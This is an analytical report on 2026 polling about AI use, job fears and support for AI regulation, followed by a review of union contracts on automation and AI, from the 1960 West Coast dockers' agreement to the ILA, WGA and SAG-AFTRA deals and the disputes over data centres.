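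The gap between non-users and heavy users could be due to chance, since the margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 9 points. The centre found a similar gap of 7 points in February and March, but it surveyed mostly the same people. Age may explain part of the gap, because people aged 30 to 49 used AI most and were the least likely to want more regulation. Even if the gap is real, it is modest. If every American answered as the heavy users did, the share saying "too little" would fall from 68 percent to 63 percent. The gap between Democrats (80 percent) and Republicans (58 percent) was nearly three times as large.

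Heavy users liked AI much more than non-users did. About 29 percent of heavy users expected it to be good for the country over the next ten years, compared with 9 percent of non-users. But the two groups were almost equally pessimistic about jobs, and they differed far less on regulation than on AI itself.

In the spring survey, 31 percent of heavy users and 26 percent of non-users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, but 43 percent of the non-users had no job. Among people who were working, the shares were about 42 percent of heavy users and 46 percent of non-users. Hartley and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found that workers who used AI were more fearful than those who didn't, so it is not settled which group worries more.

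At least across age groups, more worry about one's own job did not go with more demand for regulation. In the spring, people aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to be worried about their work (44 percent) and the least likely to say the government was doing too little (57 percent). Among people over 65, who had mostly stopped working, 8 percent were worried about their work and 73 percent said the government was doing too little. Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren's jobs, or of other issues, such as privacy or scams.

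A smaller poll in California found that workers who used AI both liked it more and feared it more, as one would expect from the voting models. DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work, But Still Doubt Its Payoff* covers 500 adults surveyed from 3 to 13 April 2026. Among workers who used AI day to day, 62 percent said it was good for workers, compared with 27 percent of non-users. But 45 percent of users thought AI could replace their own job, compared with 37 percent of all employed Californians. The 37 percent includes the users, so the gap between users and non-users must be wider than 8 points.

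These percentages are rough. If about 300 of the 500 respondents had jobs, only about 70 of them used AI often at work, and the margin of error for a group that small is around 12 percentage points. The gap between 62% and 27% would be too large to explain by sampling error, but the gap between 45% and 37% might not be.

DHM Research concluded from a poll in its own series that using AI "does not soften the call for rules". The three rules it tested were a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent, labels on AI-generated political advertisements, and disclosure of the data that companies use to train AI. Between 84 and 85 percent of Californians supported each one. This is limited evidence for the conclusion because none of the rules would take away an office worker's software or raise, so even a worker who loves AI could support all three.

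One poll suggests the opposite. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,501 adults by the polling firm Morning Consult, conducted from 27 to 30 May. It asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress. Overall, 34 percent chose their member of Congress, 26 percent chose the chief executive, and 40 percent were unsure. Among the 18 percent of adults who used AI several times a day, 44 percent chose the chief executive and 34 percent chose their member of Congress.

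Two-thirds of these very heavy users also supported a local data centre, whereas 60 percent of Annenberg's heavy users opposed one. Annenberg's group was about twice as large and included people who used AI only "many times" a month. Morning Consult asked about data centres twice, the second time with lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs and other benefits on offer, and it is unclear from the published summary which answer the two-thirds figure comes from. The Washington AI Network released the results on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

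People can trust an executive over a politician without wanting fewer rules, and many think badly of Congress for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, if AI is producing a group that resists regulation, that group is more likely to be this 18 percent than the wider group who use AI at work now and then.

AI use and anger about AI have both become more common in the United States. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent in the Rutgers University surveys, and the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 percent. Worry was almost as common among daily users (48 percent) as among Americans overall (50 percent). Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found that use was increasing while opinions of AI were getting worse.

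### Who workers expect to gain

Workers will defend AI out of self-interest only if they think it benefits them, and few American workers expect workers to gain the most from it. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,533 adults in the workforce from 11 to 16 June for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). It found that 51 percent expected widespread use of AI at work to benefit only or mostly business owners and executives. Only 6 percent thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit.

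Groundwork, a progressive advocacy group, did not publish a breakdown of the 51 percent by income or AI use, though it published both breakdowns for other questions. Half of workers without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never used AI at work, while 80 percent of graduates used it at least occasionally. Fifty-four percent of white-collar workers used it at least monthly, compared with 21 percent of blue-collar workers.

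The same well-paid graduates were the most hopeful about their own jobs. About 46 percent of graduates and 40 percent of people earning more than $100,000 thought AI would help them and improve their work, compared with 19 percent of people with a high-school education. Among people earning less than $50,000, more than a fifth expected AI to make their job worse and another 10 percent expected it to replace them.

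However, when Ipsos asked about work in general, two-thirds expected AI to make it worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. This view was about equally common at every level of income and education, so a graduate earning $120,000 may well expect AI to improve her own job but damage other people's. Self-interest would then make her wary of regulation, while concern for others would make her favour it. Ipsos's published results include no question about regulation that might show which motive is stronger.

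The findings of Groundwork's brief, subtitled "Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else", suit its politics, but a British study by King's College London found much the same. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 members of the public, with separate samples of students and employers. About two-thirds of the public, and more than half of employers, thought the gains would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Around two-thirds of the public also backed tighter regulation of AI firms even if it slowed innovation, and majorities supported retraining and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

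Workers who keep their jobs may still lose things that a raise doesn't make up for. *What is Work For?*, a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, found that a third of workers valued the work itself most in their jobs, 26 percent the pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of other people, and 17 percent status. These shares barely differed between rich and poor or between white-collar and blue-collar workers. A fifth of workers would have kept their job even if offered 120 percent of their salary to stay at home.

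Those who worked mainly for the money were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the most supportive of redistribution. But among workers who valued something else about their jobs, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system was "rigged" rose most steeply with the expectation that AI would harm jobs in their own industry. For example, an insurance adjuster who loved difficult claims and now mostly approves the software's decisions could earn 8 percent more and be angrier than before. Compensation policy would do little for her, but a workplace rule about who makes the decision might do more. The survey's author, Julian Jacobs, works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which also supported the research.

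### Four sets of beliefs about jobs and prices

In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three co-authors asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI. According to Magistro's *Mapping the Mindsets* (2026), the survey took place in November 2023 and included questions on whether AI would complement or replace workers and how it would affect wages, hiring, consumer prices and product quality.

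The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. Suppose that most people who expect AI to replace workers also expect lower wages and no fall in prices, while most who expect it to assist workers also expect higher wages and lower prices. The method would find these two groups without the researchers defining them in advance. In the real data it found four groups, which the researchers call Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains.

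Substituters, who expect AI to replace human labour, were significantly more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, automation taxes and limits on immigration. Optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining, spending on higher education and financial help for people who change industry (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). The two groups also voted differently.

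If a good experience with AI at work turned a Substituter into a Complementer, she would probably want less regulation and more compensation. Haslberger and colleagues found a similar shift when they had people use ChatGPT, as those users became less keen on limits and more supportive of training. But Borwein and her co-authors questioned each person only once, so they can't tell whether beliefs about jobs came before views on regulation. Someone may favour regulation because her party does and then adopt beliefs about jobs that justify it. The survey also took place in late 2023, when few respondents could have had much experience of AI at work.

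### How wording changes support for safety rules

Most polls on frontier-safety rules come from organisations with an interest in the result. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports majorities for oversight in every version of the question. *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the wording, so readers can see how much each version influenced the answers.

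| What respondents chose between | Stricter option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing or disagreeing that the most powerful AI needs a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% |
| Required safety measures, or no regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% |
| Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Supporting or opposing government safety tests, after hearing both sides | 59% | 23% |
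| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or required safety measures | 21% | 66% |

In this poll, 63 percent of voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 percent of the same voters preferred a ban when asked another question. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully cite a figure that suited them. Under the no-regulation option, AI companies would have no special duties and users would bear all the responsibility for illegal activity. Voters disliked this option so strongly that they would have preferred almost any alternative.

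The highest figures came from agree-or-disagree statements, which people tend to agree with. One of them, endorsed by 84 percent, combined a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it, so respondents could not accept one half and reject the other. Of the institute's eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, the one on government safety tests drew the least support, 59 percent. It included a warning that testing might give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, majorities of 59 to 69 percent found the arguments against government tests of decision-making AI convincing, but the public was more wary of unconstrained AI than of regulation.

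The objections in these questions were mostly about innovation, red tape or China. A worker who has gained from AI would have a more personal objection if she thought a rule might take away her AI software or her raise. Opponents of regulation could make that argument to her in a campaign, and the polls don't show how she would respond.

Between 19 and 22 October, Inquire, a firm that belongs to the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, questioned about 500 likely voters in Iowa and as many again in Ohio. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each of ten proposals won at least 73 percent support in both states. Government safety tests before release had the support of 85 percent in Iowa and 87 percent in Ohio. Both figures are well above the 59 percent support for a similar policy in the AI Policy Institute's poll, even though both states lean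 Republican. In each state, 67 percent preferred "reasonable" safety measures even if America did not always come first in the AI race, but few people oppose measures described as reasonable. Inquire's memo does not identify who paid for the poll.

The survey company Verasight asked 2,840 registered voters a plainer question in *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?*, published on 20 April 2026. Of these voters, 57 percent wanted significant regulation, 34 percent some and 9 percent minimal. But when asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43 percent chose the companies, 28 percent the government and 26 percent an independent body. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since most people would hold a carmaker responsible for the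 safety of its cars and still want the government to set the standards.

Wording also affects how partisan the issue appears. In Annenberg's survey, Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points on whether the government had done too little. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans chose strict regulation. Answering Annenberg's question means judging the current government, and in 2026 Democrats had reasons besides AI to judge it harshly.

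Support for federal preemption of state AI laws depends just as much on how the question is asked. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI and 15 percent wanted the states to. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16 percent would have barred states from regulating AI, while 50 percent would have let them do so until Congress acted and 20 percent would have let them set their own rules. Many people evidently want the federal government to lead and the states to keep their powers until it does.

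Support for regulation in general may not extend to frontier-safety rules, especially among the young, who include most of the missing entrants. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74 percent of people aged 18 to 29 said the government had done too little, the highest share of any age group. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 50 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted compulsory review of the most advanced models, compared with 65 percent of all voters. The two samples are small and of different kinds, but young people who want the government to act on AI may be thinking more of jobs or social media than of dangerous models.

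Rules about AI's role in workplace decisions have broader support. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring. Seventy-six percent thought employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed. Workers who keep their jobs have an obvious interest in disclosure, since the software that helps them could also be evaluating them.

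### Approval and priority in the 2026 midterms

AI was not a leading issue in the elections of 3 November 2026, despite majorities of 60 or 70 percent in polls. In a Fox News poll that May, 40 percent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But voters can call any number of issues urgent when a pollster asks about them one at a time.

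Between 6 and 12 July, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,554 adults and asked registered voters which one issue, of their own choosing, they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*). *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 29 percent named the economy, 9 percent government ethics, 7 percent immigration and 5 percent health care. AI was not among the listed categories, the smallest of which had 4 percent.

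AI ranked even lower in a September poll, coming last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The poll's sponsor would surely have preferred a higher ranking, since it is a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. Half of the same voters thought AI was moving too fast.

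The Associated Press's election poll had a similar result. It surveyed about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

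These rankings probably understate concern about AI somewhat. A voter who worries that AI is taking jobs may answer "the economy" or "jobs", and a pollster would not count that as concern about AI. In Pew's figures, however, cost of living accounted for 15 of the 29 points for the economy and taxes for 4, so at most about 10 percent of voters could have had AI and jobs in mind. The true share was presumably much lower.

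Data centres mattered more to voters than AI in general did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, though not the most important one. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republican opponents still voted for Republicans.

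For the same reason, it is hard to believe the seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio who told Inquire they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. The question mentioned only one issue, while a real election involves dozens. Battiston and colleagues found a similar gap between what people said and what they did with their petitions.

Few supporters or opponents of AI rules will change their vote over the issue, so its low priority limits both sides equally. Voters with the firmest views may have more influence in primaries, where turnout is low. Verasight, which checked its respondents against official voting records, found that 71 percent of people who had voted in the 2024 primaries wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 57 percent of the whole sample. That would put pressure on politicians to regulate if they knew about it.

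Punchbowl News surveyed senior congressional staff in spring 2026 for *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Only 6 percent put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living.

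## Union contracts on AI and automation

Unions can win rules on AI even when it is not a priority for voters or Congress. A union negotiates a contract with one or more employers, and if an employer breaks it, the union can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept. These contracts bear directly on the hypothesis because they show what organised workers who expect to keep their jobs ask for, and what they will accept in exchange for allowing automation.

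### What each clause does, and for whom

If the hypothetical insurance office had had a union when the claims software arrived, its contract might have contained any of eight kinds of clause, and different clauses would have helped different people.

| Clause | What the employer must do | Help for workers who stay | Help for workers it dismisses | Help for people not yet hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
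| Notice | Tell the union before introducing the software | Time to prepare or object | Time to look for work | None |
| Consultation | Discuss its plans with the union | Some influence over how the software works | Some, if the talks come before the dismissals | Only if the union raises hiring |
| Consent | Get the agreement of the worker or the union | A veto, or a price for agreeing | May save the job | Little, since they have no say |
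| Limits on use | Keep AI out of certain tasks or decisions | Strong while the limit lasts | May save the job | Some, because a person must do the work |
| Job guarantee | Keep current staff, or keep a number of posts filled | Strong | Prevents the dismissal | Only if it covers posts |
| Severance | Pay workers it dismisses | None, unless they are next | Money | None |
| Retraining | Teach new skills | Better prospects | A new job, if one exists | None |
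| Share of the gains | Pay workers part of the savings | Higher income | Only if the scheme includes them | Only once hired |

The wording of a job guarantee determines whether it helps young job seekers. If the insurer promises to keep its sixty current staff, it can still shrink the office by not replacing people who retire. If it promises to keep sixty posts filled, it has to hire somebody whenever an adjuster leaves, and the five graduates have a chance of being hired.

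The Culinary Workers Union's 2023 contracts with the large Las Vegas casino companies, which cover hotel staff, provide severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates a worker's job. A hotel clerk with twelve years of service would receive $24,000. The union also won advance notice of new technology, but severance does more for a clerk who is dismissed. The person who would have taken the job after her receives nothing.

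### How many workers have such clauses

Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, asked 1,634 American union members in early 2025 whether their contract required the employer to do any of six things about electronic monitoring and automated tracking tools. About 38 percent named at least one. The most common was notice before the employer introduces such tools, which 23 percent reported. Another 18 percent reported a right to an explanation of how the employer will use the data, and 12 percent reported a right to correct it. About 42 percent of members did not know what their contract required, leaving about a fifth who said it required none of the six.

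The survey covered surveillance, not job loss. It had no questions on severance, job guarantees, retraining or shares of the gains, so it does not show how common those provisions are. Many of the clauses must predate ChatGPT, because 51 percent of members whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier reported one, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a clause, though Hertel-Fernandez cannot tell whether the threat of a strike was the reason.

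Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that nearly 90 percent of the American workforce, about 130 million people, lack a union. If 38 percent of the rest have a contract clause on automated tools, that is about 4 percent of all workers. The true figure could be higher, because many union members did not know whether their contract had one, but it could not be much above 10 percent even if every union contract did.

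Clauses on generative AI are common in a few trades. The president of the NewsGuild, the main American union for journalists, told Axios that 85 to 90 of its contracts have explicit AI provisions, and unionised reporters at Politico have used theirs to force management into arbitration. In Europe, Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* cites a December 2024 study of service-sector unions in 32 countries, in which 20 percent had an agreement that addressed AI and 42 percent were in some form of talks about it. These are shares of unions, so they don't show how many workers are covered. A researcher quoted in WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* says AI clauses appeared across Europe in her second round of research, especially in Spain and Italy.

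### The West Coast dockers' bargain of 1960

Dockers on the American West Coast made the classic deal of accepting machines in return for money and security. Their union, the ILWU, had built up work rules that kept many men employed by limiting the weight of each load, fixing the size of gangs and sometimes requiring men to set cargo down on the dock and pick it up again. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union's leaders concluded that they could not resist mechanisation indefinitely, and they chose to give up the rules while they could still get something in return.

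The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers, whom the association represented, the right to change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they did not need. For example, an employer had to add four men to the basic gang when men loaded cargo by hand, but not when a machine stowed it. The union kept protection against "speed up", meaning an onerous workload for an individual, and could still stop work over genuine dangers.

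In return, the employers financed a fund that ran until July 1966. It started with $1.5 million they had already set aside, and they added $5 million a year for five and a half years:

1.5 + 5 × 5.5 = $29 million

One part of the fund guaranteed dockers pay for a minimum number of hours a week if machines or the new working methods left them with too little work. The other part paid for benefits such as early pensions. If the money ran short, the guarantees and benefits would shrink in proportion.

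FoundSF puts the savings to shippers and the industry at about $200 million over the same period, so the fund was worth about a seventh of the savings. The dockers' share was larger than that because they also won wage increases, but the employers kept most of the money.

Only "present fully registered" men could claim from the agreement's fund, so a man who joined the docks in 1962 could not. Partly registered "B" men, who got work when the list of fully registered "A" men ran out, had the ordinary welfare and holiday benefits but none from the new agreement, according to *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The wage guarantee also did not apply when a recession reduced trade. A docker with too few hours could therefore claim it only if the shortage was attributed to machines, much as a clerk under a similar agreement today would have to show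 that AI took her job.

Two less prominent terms of the deal gave the dockers who stayed a reason to defend it. If dockers stopped work in breach of the deal, employers could cut their payments to the fund by up to $13,650 a day, so a hundred-day stoppage along the whole coast would have cost the fund about $1.4 million. The union also promised to help the employers persuade the government that their contributions were tax-deductible. This was a very small political issue, but on it the workers' share of the gains did make the union an ally of its employers in Washington.

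Lincoln Fairley, then the union's research director, helped negotiate the agreement and later wrote a book about it. In a 1979 passage quoted by Air Freight News, he concluded that dockers had largely accepted the new technology, partly because it seemed inevitable and partly because it made their work easier. Danish office workers describe much the same benefit from chatbots. However, Fairley was judging his own work, and he admitted that the dockers had suffered a setback, which he called temporary.

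The union's acceptance of machinery did not last as shipping containers spread. Before the long West Coast strike of 1971, it demanded a full week's work or pay, no further cuts to gangs, more control over container work and an end to the 1960 fund. Its members had kept their jobs and shared in the earlier gains, but they asked for new restrictions once they thought the next technology would leave them with less work. The voting model of a worker who expects to lose work next fits them well.

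The dockers' union found it hard to undo its earlier concessions on automation. In 2019, during an appeal over a permit for a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cited the 1960 agreement as proof that the coast had always embraced modernisation, and pointed to later contracts in which the union had allowed automation. The dockers' next contract gave them a one-time bonus of $70 million to share, but S&P Global reported that the union had less success in offsetting what it had already conceded on automated terminals.

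### Large raises and continued opposition on the East Coast

Dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In October 2024 they stopped work for three days and won a 62 percent raise over six years, which takes the top rate from $39 to $63 an hour. But Fortune (2025) reported that the truce depended on an agreement about automation by 15 January. Talks broke off in November, and the union prepared to strike again even though it had already negotiated its raise.

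The final contract runs until September 2030. Its text, USMX's *Master Contract* (USMX is the United States Maritime Alliance, the port employers' group), forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. For other new technology, the employer has to follow a procedure:

1. The employer writes to the union's and the employers' representatives before buying the equipment.
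2. The local union and the employer have 120 days to agree on how many people will work with it.
3. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the matter.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator's decision is final.

A dispute can hold up a machine for about six months before arbitration begins, but the union cannot block the machine indefinitely. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockers may stop work.

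For semi-automated cranes, which move part of the way without an operator, the union won one extra job per crane. *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, from the union-reform magazine Labor Notes, points out that this still means less work than a conventional crane provides, because one person can supervise several of the new ones. In New Jersey, the new employees will maintain cranes rather than drive them. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it had.

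Because this guarantee covers posts, it also helps future hires, unlike the 1960 agreement. But dockers who join after October 2026 start at $30 an hour, and that rate stays fixed until the contract ends, while the top rate rises from $54 to $63. New dockers reach the top rate after four qualifying years.

East Coast dockers have also shared directly in the gains from an earlier technology, the shipping container. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid royalties on containers that dockers do not pack or unpack. Two of these royalties, each $1 a ton, go to eligible workers as extra pay. If a port handled 10 million such tons a year and had 2,000 eligible workers, the royalties would come to $20 million, or $10,000 per worker before expenses. If better cranes then raised the volume to 12 million tons while the number of eligible workers fell to 1,500, each remaining worker would get $16,000.

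A docker who keeps his job can thus earn more when machines replace his colleagues, so the gains are concentrated among the workers who remain. The 2025 settlement increased those gains because employers agreed to stop keeping half of the royalties above a certain tonnage. The union's leaders have a stake too. According to Labor Notes, the union takes 10 percent of royalties in dues but only 0.9 percent of ordinary pay, so it collects about the same amount from a $10,000 royalty as from $111,000 in wages.

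More than sixty years of container royalties did not make the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) content with automation. Its members wanted money for the containers already in use and limits on future machines, and nearly 99 percent of those who voted approved a contract that gave them some of both (ILA, 2025). This is probably the best real-world evidence against the idea that a raise makes workers support the next technology.

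The dockers' contract is not a clean test of whether workers who gain from automation become less willing to regulate it. The 62 percent raise came from a strike during a profitable period for shipping, so dockers had no reason to credit machines for it. The union may also have opposed automation partly to win more in return for accepting it. The outcome is consistent with that, since ports keep adding semi-automated cranes, with a job guaranteed for each. The vote doesn't show how much members cared about automation compared with pay, because they had to accept or reject the whole contract. Dockers told Labor Notes that they had little say in the negotiations.

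The employers argue that limits on technology reduce the work available to union members. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle no more than 775,000 containers until modern cranes nearly doubled both its volume and the hours worked. If volume and hours rose equally, the cranes saved no labour per container, and the extra work came from extra cargo. Some of that cargo may have come from other ports, whose dockers would then have lost hours.

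### Hollywood's writers and actors

American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and the contract that ended the strike covered AI as well as pay and health benefits, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Under the contract, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI software, must tell her when material it gives her came from AI, and cannot use AI output to reduce her credit. She may use AI if the studio agrees. These rules protect writers who have a job on a script.

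The writers' 2026 contract keeps those rules and adds little. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) requires studios to meet the union at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of generative AI. A studio must also notify the union if it licenses scripts to train an AI system, and must then discuss the licence on request, including payment for writers, "if any". The duty to notify applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and the system is commercial and open to the public, so a studio that trained its own private system on its own scripts would not have to notify the union under this clause.

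Money was a more immediate concern than AI for the writers in 2026, just as other problems were for voters in the midterms. Most minimum rates will rise by about 11 percent over four years. The union also made its health fund a key focus of the talks, because the industry had shrunk and fewer working writers were left to support the fund. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026) projects at least $321 million in extra contributions to the fund, including $280 million in new money from the companies.

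A minimum staffing rule that does not mention AI may help young writers more than the contract's AI clauses. On many series, studios must employ at least two writers during production in addition to the person in charge, and the new contract extends this rule to more streaming shows. The rule creates jobs that software cannot fill, and studios can split each job between several writers.

The actors' rules are more detailed. They distinguish a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a real performer, from a "synthetic", an AI-generated character that passes for human but resembles no identifiable person. The 2023 contract required consent for many uses of a replica, but a studio could use one without asking to dub a performance into another language. It could also use a synthetic after notifying the union and bargaining over it. *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*,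 from the Association of Talent Agents, sets out the changes:

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Dubbing with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replica that the studio did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | At least a day performer's rate, plus repeat payments where a live performance would earn them |
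| Replica during a strike | No explicit protection | Studio may not use it where the actor could have refused consent and refused to work |
| Synthetic in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Studios do not intend to use one unless it adds "significant additional value", and the union can seek damages above what an actor would have earned |

The rules on replicas mostly protect people whose face or voice is already worth copying. The rule on synthetics protects a role before a studio has hired anyone for it, so it could help an actor who has never had a part. Few contract clauses do as much for would-be entrants who never get hired. The rule's weakness is that an arbitrator will have to interpret its test of "significant additional value".

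The ban on using replicas during strikes also protects the union's bargaining power. If studios could keep filming with digital copies of striking actors, a strike would lose much of its force, and the union would find every other clause harder to defend in the next negotiation. More than 91 percent of votes cast were for the contract, but only 19 percent of eligible members voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

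### Whether contracts replace laws or lead to them

Workers with a good contract have less need for a law. In the writers' agreement, the union waived a 2025 California law, the Workplace Know Your Rights Act, for everyone the contract covers. The studios had asked for the waiver, and promised only to make "best efforts" to give writers the state's notice of their rights. That law does not concern AI, but a union could also trade away a state AI rule for something it values more, if the law allowed it.

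Unions have at least as many reasons to want both contract protections and laws as to rely on contracts alone. Contracts expire, and the ban on full automation at East Coast ports lasts only until 2030. A unionised employer that must keep a person on every crane also competes with firms that don't have to, so the union and even the employer may prefer a law that binds everyone. Contract clauses can also serve as drafts for such laws. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that rules negotiated by unions could easily become federal policy if Congress found the will.

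Workers may also learn from their contracts what to ask for. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, members who said their contracts had clauses on automated tools were more likely to say they understood how these tools affected their work and had a say in how their employer used technology. They were also more likely to have an opinion on these questions at all. But people who already follow such matters may know their contracts better. Hertel-Fernandez did not ask about support for AI laws, so the survey cannot show whether satisfied members stop wanting them.

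Groups close to the unions want Congress to make collective bargaining easier. The Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* in November 2026 with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. In it, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue that employers are deploying AI in a labour market that already favours them, that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. They support bills like the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would penalise employers who break labour law and override state laws that let workers in unionised workplaces avoid paying union fees.

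Employers' groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce have fought that bill for years. They argue that it would take away workers' choice about paying a union, turn many independent contractors into employees against their wishes, and expose companies to strikes over disputes they are not part of. Port employers also object to lost capacity. These objections have some force for AI in particular, because a six-month procedure is more practical for a crane that will be used for decades than for software that its maker updates every few weeks.

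Stronger bargaining rights would help most where workers could then organise. *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance*, from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, concedes that this is difficult in the sectors where AI exposure is highest and union membership lowest, and urges unions to recruit there. Most of these jobs are in offices, where few people have ever belonged to a union. Dockers can close a coast's ports in three days, but claims adjusters have much less power to disrupt their employer's work, and a strike might barely affect an insurer with good software.

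Even a powerful union would do little for people who were never hired because of AI or automation, since they cannot vote on its contracts. The 1960 agreement excluded even dockers who were already working but only partly registered, as insider-outsider theory would predict. A union has a reason to bargain for future hires only if its members care about them or its leaders want their dues.

Union contracts also bind only the employer. An insurer can promise its staff notice, severance or a human decision, but it cannot promise that the company that built the software has tested it for dangerous abilities. Among these contracts, the Hollywood clause on licences comes closest to covering AI developers, and it concerns who sells them scripts and performances. A union could win all its workplace demands without its members ever having to form a view on frontier-safety rules.

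## Unions, parties and the 2026 disputes over AI jobs and data centres

In 2026, American unions disagreed openly about data centres. Their dispute is the clearest case so far of gains from AI dividing a political coalition. But it is only indirect evidence on whether workers who keep their jobs and gain from AI become less willing to regulate it, because electricians and pipefitters gain from building data centres, not from using AI at work.

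### Work for the building trades

Apart from data centres, the construction market was weak in 2026. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private spending on other non-residential construction was nearly 8 percent lower in June than a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction that month. Over two years, data centre spending came to more than $133 billion, or about $5.5 billion a month.

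Construction workers can earn a lot per hour and still struggle to find steady work. Building data centres in Northern Virginia has given members of Local 26, a branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), far more hours, and the branch has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. AI has given young people a way into this trade, whereas it kept them out of the hypothetical insurance office.

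These electricians know where their extra hours come from and have a union that can act on it, which may not be true of the insurance adjuster. They also have more to lose from a freeze. An adjuster keeps her raise if the government stops AI from advancing, but an electrician's job ends when the building is finished, so she needs the next data centre. Office workers who like their AI software will therefore probably react less strongly than the building trades have.

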